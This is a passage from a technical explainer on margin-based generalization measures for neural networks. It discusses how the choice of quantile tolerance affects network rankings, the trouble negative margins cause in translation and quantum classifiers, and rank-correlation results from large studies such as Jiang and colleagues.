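The capacity formulas for the last two measures include the number of units in each layer, hᵢ, but the plots omit these factors. Doubling the number of hidden units doubles the omitted factor, so the capacity falls only if the plotted value falls by more than half.

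If the results are insensitive to ε, a different percentile would not have prevented these failures. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) instead proves a tighter bound for two-layer ReLU networks. This bound decreases as the number of hidden units grows and correlates with the test error.

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested sharpness, which is roughly how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Sharpness doesn't involve the margin, and it did worse, ranking some of the true-label and random-label networks in the wrong order and predicting poorly in the confusion-set experiment.

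### When a ranking must survive

Suppose networks A and B have positive quantile margins γ_A(ε) and γ_B(ε), and let N_A and N_B be the norm terms in the numerators of their capacities. Network A has the lower complexity when N_A/γ_A(ε)² is less than N_B/γ_B(ε)², which is equivalent to

γ_A(ε)/γ_B(ε) > √(N_A/N_B).

The right-hand side does not depend on ε. If the ratio of the margins stays on the same side of this number throughout a range of tolerances, the ranking does not change within that range.

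One network compares better than another at every tolerance in a range if its margins are larger at every quantile in that range and its norm term is no larger, or if its normalized margins are larger at every quantile. Bartlett and colleagues plotted normalized margins for several data sets, and some of the distributions barely overlap. The margins of a network trained on MNIST were all far to the right of those for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST network has the larger normalized margin at essentially any tolerance. Other distributions were much closer. Random labels on MNIST gave margins only slightly to the left of those for random labels on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. For pairs this close, a different tolerance could reverse the order.

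A ranking also stays the same if the difference in norms outweighs any change in the margin ratio. If N_B is 400 times N_A, network B's quantile margin would have to be more than 20 times A's to reverse the order.

This may explain the 2017 result. Most of the norm terms multiply a quantity across layers, so a moderate difference in each layer becomes a large difference in the product. In a ten-layer network, weights 20% larger in every layer raise the product of the squared norms by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Larger weights alone would also raise the margins and leave the ratio unchanged. But all the networks were trained to the same loss threshold, which probably kept their margins similar.

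The loss threshold of 0.0001 also limits how small the quantile margins can be. If the loss is that low in test mode, the margins must be at least 2.3, 4.6, 6.2 and 6.9 at tolerances of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, by the argument given earlier for the 5th percentile. If no quantile margin at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 were above 20, the ratio of two networks' margins would always be below 9, and its square below 80. A hundredfold difference in the norm terms would then determine the ranking at every tolerance in that range.

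The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Neyshabur and colleagues plotted only the ratio of norm to margin. Bartlett and colleagues found that raw margins were similar for true and random labels and separated only after normalization, which fits the explanation. However, they used AlexNet, an older design than VGG, and trained it without batch normalization.

### A reversal between two common tolerances

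Suppose networks A and B have equal norms and normally distributed margins. Network A's margins have mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and network B's have mean 7 and standard deviation 2.

| Tolerance ε | Quantile margin of A | Quantile margin of B | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −2.4 | 0.8 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 2.3 | B |
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 3.7 | B |
| 0.067 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Equal |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | A |
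| 0.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 | A |

The quantile margins are 10 + 4z for A and 7 + 2z for the other classifier, where z is the ε-quantile of the standard normal distribution. They are equal at z = −1.5, which corresponds to ε = 0.067. A has the larger quantile margin above that tolerance because its mean is higher, and the smaller one below it because its margins are more spread out.

The comparison reverses within the range that Neyshabur and colleagues call reasonable, and between two commonly used percentiles. B does better at the 5th percentile, which they chose, while A does better at the 10th, which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues used two years later.

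A difference in norms can move the crossing point or remove it. If the norm that divides B's margins is twice A's, normalizing halves B's margins relative to A's, and the curves cross at ε = 0.015. If A's norm is twice B's, halving A's margins gives them a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which leaves B ahead by 2 at every tolerance.

With equal norms, neither ranking is right in every case. The generalization bound gives one way to choose between them, because it adds the tolerance to the penalty. With C/√m = 0.5 and the confidence term left out, the lowest possible sum is 0.183 for B and 0.192 for A, so B ranks first. With a quarter of the data, C/√m doubles to 1, the lowest sums are 0.317 for B and 0.305 for A, and A ranks first. The order changes because less data makes the penalty larger, so the sum is lowest at a higher tolerance, where A has the larger margin.

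### Low and high quantiles during training

The same kind of reversal can occur between two stages of training a single network, as it did in the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhu and colleagues trained. Its high margins shrank during overfitting while its low ones kept improving. The later, overfitted network therefore has a larger margin than the earlier one at a low quantile, but a smaller margin at a high quantile.

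The normalized margins move in opposite directions because the Lipschitz bound in their denominator also changes during training. Suppose the bound grows from 1 to 1.5 between two stages, while the 5th percentile of the raw margins rises from 1 to 3 and the 80th percentile rises from 20 to 24. After normalization, the 5th percentile rises from 1 to 2, but the 80th falls from 20 to 16.

For the narrower network, which had five convolutional layers with 50 channels (filtered images) each, Zhu and colleagues measured how closely the inverse of each quantile margin followed the training and test errors during training. The inverse margins at low quantiles followed the training error, and those at high quantiles followed the test error. The quantile q = 0.6 gave a good stopping point both with the original labels and with 10% of them corrupted. In another plot of the run with corrupted labels,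 q = 0.8 also gave a good stopping point.

They repeated the comparison with wider versions of their own network and with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, another standard image network. They also added two data sets, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of a large photograph collection. On CIFAR-10, training margins predicted the trend in test error for the 100-channel network but not for the 400-channel network. On CIFAR-100, they predicted it for AlexNet but not for VGG-16 or ResNet-18. On Mini-ImageNet, they predicted it for all three of these networks.

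Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to networks that are too powerful for their data. Such a network can raise all its margins together, without lowering high margins to raise low ones, even as its test error gets worse. Whether this happens depends on the data as well as the number of weights. ResNet-18 could raise all its margins on CIFAR-100 but not on the more difficult Mini-ImageNet.

Even in the failures, a high quantile could be somewhat informative. The 400-channel network's test error on noisy CIFAR-10 had two local minima during training, and the inverse margin at q = 0.95 had minima at about the same times. The share of margins below a fixed level could rarely identify both, because each minimum required a different level. For ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10, the inverse margin at q = 0.95 again had two minima, but it was lower at the one with the higher test error. The margins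 there were larger throughout the distribution, so every tolerance would have given the same wrong ranking.

Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing the quantile whose rank correlation with the test error is highest, but this requires the test errors that the margin is supposed to predict. A developer who already has those errors can stop training when they are lowest. It is therefore uncertain how well these quantiles would work in practice. To be useful, a quantile chosen on one network would need to work on others, and the values in these examples range from 0.6 to 0.95.

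The result also depends on how one estimates the Lipschitz constant. For the 400-channel network, a fast estimate was on the order of 10¹⁹ and a more accurate one 10³. If the estimates differed only by a constant factor, the choice would not affect comparisons between stages of the same run, but they also grow at different rates. The more accurate one can grow faster, which makes the high margins shrink in more cases, so the method works for more networks.

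These quantiles are far above the range of 0.001 to 0.1, so the study does not contradict the 2017 claim. They are also too high for a useful error bound, since a tolerance of 0.95 adds 95 percentage points to the bound. At that level, the quantile margin can only be an empirical indicator of when overfitting begins.

### Stable rankings in later experiments

*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) later compared the whole margin distributions of 100 networks trained on a two-class task made from CIFAR images. The networks had the same architecture and training settings but differed in the spread of their random starting weights. The area under the curve of normalized margins predicted the test error well, and the number of examples with small margins predicted its range. Since both the low end and the whole curve were informative, the choice of tolerance probably mattered little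 here.

In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can have larger normalized margins than another across the distribution and still generalize worse. They trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits with either true or random labels, using a loss that pushes every training margin toward a chosen target. With targets of 1 for true labels and 10 for random labels, and no constraint on the weights, the true-label network had the larger normalized margins. When they fixed the size of each layer's weights and raised the random-label target to 100, the random-label network had the larger normalized margins, although its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the true-label network. Because the loss pushes all of a network's margins toward one value, changing the tolerance would have made little difference.

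Farhang and colleagues also ran a version of the confusion-set experiment in which two networks learned the same 500 digits with the same target margins, but one also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits. Their normalized margin distributions overlapped, yet their test performance differed significantly. The 2017 experiment did not hold the normalized margins equal, and the norm-based measures could distinguish the networks. In a standard training setup, Farhang and colleagues found that test performance closely tracked the normalized margin, so their counterexamples do not make the measure useless in ordinary comparisons.

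The training method can affect norm-based measures much more than the tolerance does. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on growing subsets of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They divided a path norm by a robust margin, for which they give the 10th percentile as an example. With SGD with momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back to between 100,000 and a million. The test error barely changed across these settings, but dividing by the margin did not remove the differences between them.

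A difference of six orders of magnitude in the norm can easily outweigh any effect of the tolerance ε. A ranking of networks whose norms differ this much could therefore be the same at every tolerance and still reflect the optimizer more than the test error.

### A procedure for comparing networks

Researchers should fix ε before they look at the test errors. Otherwise they can try tolerances until one happens to give a good correlation. They can use the training data to choose it, since ε should exceed the expected share of mislabelled examples and k should be large enough for a stable estimate. Researchers who copy a value from the literature still have to choose among several, since Nagarajan and Kolter used 1%, Neyshabur and colleagues used 5%, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses 10%.

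The next step is to plot each network's normalized quantile margin against the tolerance ε. A logarithmic scale for ε gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 as much space as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. The plot requires almost no extra computation, because the sorted margins already contain every point on the curve. If two curves do not cross, the networks have the same order at every plotted tolerance. If they cross, the report should state where.

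Small differences between the curves may be due to sampling error when the margins come from a random subset of the training images. In the example above, the quantile margins of A and B differ by 0.29 at ε = 0.05. If a developer measured each network on its own random subset of 1,000 images, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.30, so the measured order could easily be wrong.

The results should include several tolerances, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with the one fixed in advance marked as the main result. *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (Ryu, Hur and Park, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for three percentiles on 19,440 simulated quantum models. With many networks, counting the pairs that change order is useful. For example, ten networks form 45 pairs. If 3 of those pairs change order between ε = 0.01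 and ε = 0.1, Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87.

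## What happens when the network does not fit its training data

The claim that rankings hardly depend on the tolerance ε comes from networks with zero training error, whose margins are all positive. Many networks misclassify some training examples. For these, the choice of ε can determine whether the quantile margin is usable, because the quantile margin is negative once the number of errors reaches k.

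### The sign of the quantile margin

The quantile margin M(k), with k = ⌈εm⌉, is zero or negative exactly when the network misclassifies or ties on at least k training examples. At a tolerance of 10%, a training error of 10% is therefore enough to make the margin zero or negative.

Suppose a network has the following margins on 20 training examples:

−3.0, −1.5, −0.8, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8

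The network makes four errors. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, k is 2 and the quantile margin is −1.5. The margin becomes positive only when k is at least 5, which requires ε above 0.2.

Complexity measures usually have the margin in the denominator. The table shows three common forms for a range of quantile margins γ.

| Quantile margin γ | 1/γ | 1/γ² | −2 log γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
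| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| −0.1 | −10 | 100 | Undefined |
| −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Undefined |

A lower value should indicate a smaller generalization gap. But under 1/γ, the network with a margin of −0.1 has the lowest value in the table, and every network with a negative margin ranks ahead of every network with a positive one. Under 1/γ², margins of 2.0 and −2.0 both give 0.25, and among negative margins the worst ones rank first. This mistake is easy to miss because 0.25 looks like any other result, whereas the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined.

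Ranking networks by γ itself avoids the jump at zero, but normalizing negative margins favors networks with larger norms. If two networks both have a quantile margin of −2 and their norms are 1 and 10, their normalized margins are −2 and −0.2, so the second network ranks higher. If both margins were 2, it would rank lower.

The generalization bound also requires a positive γ. With C/√m = 0.5 and γ = −0.1, the penalty would be −5, which would make the upper bound on the error rate negative. The bound still applies to networks with training errors, as long as γ is positive.

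### Negative margins in machine translation

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, encountered this problem when they trained 360 Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate German into English. They used between 160,000 and 2.56 million sentence pairs and varied the learning rate, width and depth. A translation network produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is a separate classification with its own margin. Following Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, they took the 10th percentile of the training margins, which stayed negative throughout training in all the translation experiments.

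Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large vocabulary, which makes the data hard to fit completely. The margin is positive only if the correct token scores higher than all of the thousands of wrong ones. Suppose the correct token beats each wrong one with probability 0.9999, independently of the others. With 10 labels, it beats all the wrong ones 99.9% of the time, but with 10,000 labels it does so only 37% of the time. Real scores are not independent, but a larger vocabulary still includes more wrong tokens that could score higher than the correct one. Language also often allows several good continuations, such as "begin" and "start", but only one is labeled correct in each training example.

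They defined the inverse margin as 1/γ², so it stayed positive even though γ was negative. The inverse margin's correlations in their study are therefore not a fair test of margin theory. They acknowledge that a negative γ violates the bound's requirement, and point out that one usually applies the bound by choosing the γ that gives the lowest total, instead of fixing a percentile.

Training errors cause another difficulty, which would remain even if the margins were positive. When every network has zero training error, the one with the smallest generalization gap also has the lowest test error. Otherwise, these can be different networks. A network with 5% training error and 20% test error has a gap of 15 percentage points, while one with 25% training error and 30% test error has a gap of 5 points but makes more errors on new data. In the translation experiments, measures based on the size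 of the weights tracked the gap well but often ranked networks in the opposite order to their test performance.

Yang and colleagues instead favoured measures of the shape of the weight distribution, mainly because these predict test performance directly and require no data. For each weight matrix W, they computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW and fitted a curve to their distribution, such as a power law proportional to x^(−α). According to the theory behind these measures, training builds up correlations in the weights, which increase the number of very large eigenvalues and lower α. During training, several shape measures had some of the highest rank correlations with translation quality.

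However, on 51 pretrained language models, none of the measures correlated particularly strongly with quality, and adding networks trained at very high learning rates could reverse the overall trend. Shape measures also contain no information about individual training examples, so they replace the quantile margin rather than repair it.

### Quantum classifiers

The most detailed comparison of percentiles for networks with training errors comes from quantum machine learning. A quantum classifier passes its input through a circuit of quantum gates, some with adjustable rotation angles, and measures one or more quantum bits, or qubits. Each measurement outcome corresponds to a label, and its probability is that label's score, so margins lie between −1 and 1. The gates preserve the length of the quantum state, so training cannot increase the margins by scaling up weights.

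Hur and Park (2024), in *Understanding Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning with Margins*, adapted the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues to quantum classifiers. They trained simulated eight-qubit circuits to recognize four phases of matter from 20 examples with true, half-random or fully random labels. As they randomized more labels, both the margins and test accuracy fell. The lower quartile, median and mean of the margins all predicted the generalization gap better than parameter counts did.

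Hur and Park used the median in their main plots because the lower quartile was sometimes zero, which made its inverse infinite. This happened when the labels were fully random and the circuits were too simple to fit them. With 20 examples, the lower quartile is the fifth smallest margin, so five errors are enough to make it zero.

Ryu and colleagues extended this work in 2026 to 19,440 simulated training runs on ordinary images. Each run learned one of three two-label tasks, which were telling apart handwritten 1s and 6s, two classes of handwritten Japanese characters, or coats and ankle boots. Each task had 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images, all compressed to two numbers per image. The runs covered 144 circuit designs with four to eight qubits, nine combinations of batch size and learning rate, and five random seeds.

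With two labels, the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct label. Ryu and colleagues recorded negative margins as zero, so the qth percentile of the margins is exactly zero when the training error exceeds q percent. The inverse of the percentile is then infinite instead of negative, which correctly places these runs at the bad end of the ranking. But the runs all tie, whether the true percentile was −0.01 or −0.9.

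They judged each measure by two criteria, both based on pairs of training settings:

- **Conditional independence.** This score measures how much knowing which setting has the higher complexity reveals about which has the larger generalization gap. A score of 0 means it reveals nothing, and 1 means it settles the question. A setting such as circuit depth could affect both quantities and create a misleading association, so the test holds one or two settings fixed at a time and reports the lowest score over all such choices.
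- **Sign error.** This is the weighted share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order, where the two members differ in only one setting. Random guessing gives 0.5. Ryu and colleagues left out pairs whose gaps were too close to order reliably, computed the sign error separately for each combination of the remaining settings, and reported the 90th percentile of the results. A value of 0.71 means that in a tenth of these combinations, at least 71% of the weighted pairs were in the wrong order.

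| Measure | Runs where the percentile is zero | Conditional independence (higher is better) | Sign error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse 10th percentile | 9,279 (47.7%) | 0.0109 | 0.708 |
| Inverse 25th percentile | 1,149 (5.9%) | 0.0110 | 0.702 |
| Inverse median | 0 | 0.0046 | 0.712 |
| Margin loss at γ = 0.05 | Does not apply | 0.0156 | 0.706 |
| Margin loss at γ = 0.1 | Does not apply | 0.0134 | 0.706 |
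| Margin loss at γ = 0.2 | Does not apply | 0.0096 | 0.708 |

Using the 25th percentile instead of the median more than doubled the conditional-independence score and lowered the sign error. The same change improved both scores for the four other measures that combined the margin with the number of qubits or parameters. The 10th percentile also did better than the median on both criteria, but its results are hard to trust because almost half of its values were infinite and it lost about a third of the combinations used to compute the sign error. Ryu and colleagues therefore used the median in their main comparison.

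The margin loss, the fraction of training examples with margins of at most γ, did better than the inverse median on both criteria at all three levels of γ. At γ = 0.1, its sign error was lower by 0.0069, with a 95% interval from 0.0034 to 0.0111. The inverse 25th percentile had a slightly lower sign error than any of the margin losses, even though it was infinite in 5.9% of runs. Since the margin loss counts every misclassified training example, some of its predictive power may come from the training error alone, which the comparison did not include.

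All of these measures were weak predictors. If both orders of a pair are equally likely, a conditional-independence score of 0.011 corresponds to ordering about 56% of pairs correctly, and 0.0046 to about 54%. The average sign error of the inverse median was 0.48, barely better than guessing. The number of parameters was an even weaker predictor, with a conditional-independence score of 0.0002, a 90th-percentile sign error of 0.772 and an average sign error of 0.50.

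Ryu and colleagues also proved a bound for circuits that learn how to encode their input data. It adds a penalty of about √(L/m), where L is the number of trainable encoding parameters. A measure modelled on this bound had a sign error only 0.0007 lower than that of the inverse median, which is within the uncertainty, even though the measure's weighting was tuned on the same runs.

### Comparing the remedies

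The 20 margins from the beginning of this section show how the possible remedies differ. Suppose the network gets worse, and the margins of 0.3 and 0.6 fall to −0.3 and −0.6.

| Summary | Four errors | Six errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 20% | 30% |
| 10th percentile | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 25th percentile | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Median | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Margin loss at γ = 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10th percentile of the correctly classified examples | 0.6 | 1.1 |

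**A larger tolerance** leaves the definition unchanged, but ε must exceed the highest training error of any network in the comparison. A tolerance only just above a network's training error is too small, because the margin may be close to zero and its inverse enormous. If training errors range from 2% to 30%, a tolerance of 35% ignores 35% of the data even for the network with 2% error.

A larger tolerance also weakens the generalization bound. In the earlier example, the margins were normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and the lowest sum of tolerance and penalty was 0.14. If the mean falls to 3, the training error is 16% and the lowest sum rises to about 0.62, at a tolerance of about 37%.

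**The median** is positive whenever the training error is below 50%, which is why it worked in all 19,440 quantum runs. A two-label classifier with an error of 50% or more is no better than guessing, but with 100 labels, a network that gets 40% of its training examples right is far better than guessing and still has a negative median. The median also gives little information about difficult examples. In the table, it does not change when the training error rises by half.

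**The margin loss at a fixed γ** is always between 0 and 1 and can be used directly in the bound. But someone has to choose γ, and the right choice depends on the scale of the scores. For a quantum classifier with two labels, γ = 0.1 always means a probability of 55% for the correct label, whereas logit margins need normalizing first. Even the scale of probability margins can shift. Ryu and colleagues note that noise in quantum hardware would shrink the margins, which would raise the margin loss at a given γ.

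The margin loss can also fail to distinguish between networks. It is zero for every network whose margins all exceed γ. In the table, it stays at 35% because the two examples that became errors already counted toward it.

Dropping the misclassified examples guarantees positive margins. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* does this for distances to the decision boundary, partly so that it can take their logarithms. It also cites a 1998 result by Bartlett suggesting that using only correctly classified examples might give a better bound when they make up most of the data.

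The drawback of excluding training errors is that a network's score can improve when it makes more of them. In the table, the two examples with the smallest positive margins become errors and drop out, so the 10th percentile of the rest rises from 0.6 to 1.1. In effect, this method uses a tolerance that is larger than 10% and differs between networks: 0.6 is the sixth smallest of all 20 margins, a tolerance of 30%, and 1.1 is the eighth smallest, a tolerance of 40%. Comparing the two values is therefore misleading.

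When comparing networks with different training errors, the margin loss at several fixed levels of the normalized margin is probably the best default. It never becomes infinite or changes sign, and it counts misclassified examples. Researchers should also report the training error, to show how much of the margin loss comes from those examples.

### From small quantum models to ordinary networks

The rule about the sign of the quantile margin holds for any classifier, but the share of runs it affects depends on the models and the data. The circuits in the 2026 study had between 16 and 192 trainable parameters and received only two numbers per image, so it is unsurprising that many misclassified more than 10% of their training images. Image networks with millions of weights can often fit all their training data, which makes every percentile of their margins positive. Translation networks are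 closer to the quantum circuits in how well they fit their training data.

It is less clear whether low percentiles are also more informative in ordinary networks. In the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhu and colleagues trained, low quantiles followed the training error and high quantiles followed the test error, which suggests the opposite. But they compared stages of a single training run, while Ryu and colleagues compared finished models with different settings.

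In two of the three quantum tasks, the generalization gaps were spread roughly evenly around zero, and many were small enough that chance in the choice of test images could explain them. By contrast, the gaps of the 216 convolutional networks in *Predicting the Generalization Gap* ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points. Larger gaps are easier to measure, which makes it easier to recognize a good measure.

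The quantum study could also compare inverse margins without dividing by a norm, although Ryu and colleagues caution that the bound still depends on the number of qubits and the range of operations a circuit can perform. Ordinary networks need normalization because their norms can differ by orders of magnitude and outweigh any effect of the choice of percentile.

Non-positive quantile margins can still arise in experiments on ordinary image networks. Researchers who test complexity measures need networks with a wide range of generalization gaps, but small gaps are hard to produce with standard training. In some of the 216 networks, a heavy penalty on large weights reduced the gap by lowering the training accuracy. Researchers who include such networks in a comparison should check the sign of every quantile margin before inverting or squaring it.

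## How well quantile margins predict performance on new data

Researchers test a complexity measure by training many networks, computing the measure for each, and checking whether networks with higher values have larger generalization gaps. In the largest such test, the inverse of the 10th-percentile margin ranked networks by generalization gap only slightly better than chance. Measures that divide a norm by this margin ranged from moderately good to much worse than chance, depending mostly on which norm was used.

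### Comparing networks one setting at a time

These tests usually compare rankings, because a measure and a gap have different units. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones. It is 1 for a perfect measure and about 0 for random guessing. Without ties, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means 30% of pairs are in the wrong order.

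A measure can get a high τ even if it has nothing to do with generalization. The networks in a test differ in their hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers. If deeper networks happen to have smaller gaps, any quantity that falls with depth will correlate with the gap. In their 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that orders networks of different depths perfectly but guesses at random between networks of the same depth. They calculated that it would reach a τ of 0.362 on their own networks.

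They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. Suppose three networks differ only in their dropout rate:

| Dropout rate | Generalization gap | Inverse margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 17 points | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 0.11 |

The inverse margin orders the last two networks correctly and gets the other two pairs wrong, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. The average τ over all groups that vary the dropout rate is the score for dropout, and the average of the scores for all the hyperparameters is called Ψ. The measure that tracks only depth has a Ψ of 0.11.

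### Scores from more than 10,000 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each. For each hyperparameter, the networks form 729 groups of three that differ only in that hyperparameter. The team repeated the experiment five times and ran it once more on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained without data augmentation and stopped each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. By the argument given earlier for the 5th percentile, the 10th-percentile margin must be at least 2.25 at that loss, so negative margins were not a problem.

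The table shows the CIFAR-10 scores of four measures. The sharpness measure is based on how much an adversary can change the weights, in proportion to each weight's size, before the training error exceeds 10%. A network that tolerates only small changes is sharp.

| Hyperparameter varied | Inverse margin | Path norm / margin | Product of spectral norms / margin | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
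| Batch size | 0.31 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.59 | 0.02 | −0.78 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.23 | 0.15 | −0.70 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.76 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 0.82 |
| Optimizer | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.17 | 0.30 |
| Penalty on large weights | −0.21 | 0.28 | −0.15 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.12 | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.52 |
| All pairs (τ) | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.57 | 0.48 |

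The inverse margin gets about 44% of pairs wrong, and most of its success comes from depth. Without the depth row, its average falls from 0.12 to 0.015, while the average for path norm over margin falls to 0.20 and the average for sharpness to 0.46. Dropout is its worst case. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but it also tended to reduce the margin, so the inverse margin got about 80% of those pairs wrong. (The paper's appendix prints the inverse-margin scores with all their signs reversed. The signs here follow the main text, which concludes that larger margins go with better generalization.)

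The SVHN results have the same weakness. The appendix lists a median margin for that data set, and its correlation with the gap was −0.38 over all pairs. The correlation should be negative, because this margin is not inverted. But the average correlation over the seven hyperparameters was only −0.06, and without depth it was 0.09, which has the wrong sign.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues scored a hypothetical measure equal to the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It reached a τ of 0.71 and a Ψ of 0.49. Sharpness scored slightly higher on Ψ but much lower on τ, so even the best measure left much of the ranking unexplained.

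Stopping training at a fixed loss made this a hard test for a raw margin. The loss is computed from the same differences between logits as the margin, so fixing it removes much of the variation in margins. If networks train for a fixed time instead, some fit their data much more closely than others, and the training loss alone can then predict the gap. The losses still differed slightly in this test because the researchers estimated them from 100 random batches. These differences had a τ of 0.149 with the gap, slightly more than the inverse margin's 0.124.

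### How much the margin adds to a norm

The appendix also gives scores for several norms with and without the margin, which shows how much the division matters.

| Norm | τ, norm alone | τ, norm / margin | Ψ, norm alone | Ψ, norm / margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.280 | 0.305 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.570 | −0.482 | −0.456 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.297 | −0.295 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
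| Sum version of the Frobenius norms | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.378 | 0.381 |

Dividing by the margin changes each score by at most 0.03. As suggested earlier for the 2017 experiments, this is probably because networks trained to the same loss have similar margins, while their norms can differ greatly.

How a measure combines the layers matters far more. The last two rows use the same layer norms, and without the margin their scores are identical for every hyperparameter except depth. When only depth varies, the product scores −0.91 and the sum scores 0.91. Adding layers usually makes the product larger, but in this experiment deeper networks had smaller gaps. This difference in how the measures handle depth changes τ from −0.30 for the product to 0.42 for the sum.

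The spectral norms correlated with performance in the wrong direction for all seven hyperparameters, not only for depth. Jiang and colleagues found that training methods that add randomness, such as dropout, can increase a network's norms while improving its performance on new data. A bound that increases with the norms then ranks the better network as the worse one.

A measure that is consistently wrong still contains information. The conditional-independence score ignores direction, and on it the product of spectral norms over the margin scored 0.048, close to sharpness at 0.054. The inverse margin scored 0.005, which corresponds to ordering about 54% of pairs correctly. Reversing the spectral measure would make use of its information, but would contradict the bound that motivated it.

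Sharpness did worse than the norm-based measures in the 2017 experiments. The version that did best in 2019 scales each change to a weight by the size of that weight, which prevents the change from reversing the signs of small weights. The 2017 experiments also relied partly on random labels, which Jiang and colleagues regard as an artificial way to produce large gaps because the data change along with the networks.

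### Averages and worst cases

An average over hyperparameters can hide a setting in which a measure fails badly, as it does for the inverse margin and dropout. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalization should hold in every setting it claims to cover. The paper therefore judges 24 measures, derived from those in the 2019 study, by their highest sign error (the share of pairs in the wrong order) in any experimental environment.

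A study that made 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN concluded that "no measure is robust". Some measures had low errors in most environments, including several that did well in 90% of the SVHN environments, but each failed in at least one environment.

Whether a measure should be judged by its worst case depends on the purpose. One environment in which a measure reverses the order of the networks is enough to refute the claim that it explains generalization. A developer choosing between two networks might accept a measure that works in nine environments out of ten, if the two networks resemble those in the tests. The inverse margin's poor dropout score matters even to that developer, because dropout is a common setting to change.

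### Using more of the distribution

A single quantile discards most of the margin distribution. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) kept more of it and got much better results. The researchers estimated each training example's distance to the decision boundary at several layers, summarized each layer's distances with statistics such as the quartiles, and fitted a linear regression to predict the generalization gap from the logarithms of these statistics. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

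Using logarithms amounts to multiplying margins instead of adding them. If two statistics q₁ and q₂ have regression coefficients −2 and −1, the prediction depends on −2 log q₁ − log q₂, which equals −log(q₁²q₂). Doubling q₁ then has the same effect whether q₁ was small or large. The study also found that normalizing the distances and using their distribution instead of the smallest distance were important.

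These results are not directly comparable with a τ of 0.12, because a regression learns its coefficients from networks whose gaps are known, while the inverse margin can be calculated without them. Jiang and colleagues, who included most of the 2018 researchers, listed this as one limitation of the earlier work. They also noted that the 2018 networks did not vary in depth and could have very different training errors. Differences in training error make the gap easier to predict, since a network that fits its training data poorly often has a small gap.

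The 2018 study therefore supports using several quantiles at several layers, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra quantiles, because it also changed the kind of margin, the number of layers and the method of prediction.

### Distances in input space

Distances measured from the original image have predicted performance on new data less reliably than distances measured at hidden layers. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, compared the two on networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The competition's 550 networks form eight groups, and the networks in each group were trained on the same data set with different hyperparameters. All the networks have a training loss near zero, so ranking them by test accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by the gap between training and test accuracy.

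The measure for each network is the mean distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. The table gives the rank correlation between this mean and test accuracy, and a higher correlation is better.

| Networks and data | Input distance | First hidden layer | All hidden layers | Constrained input distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
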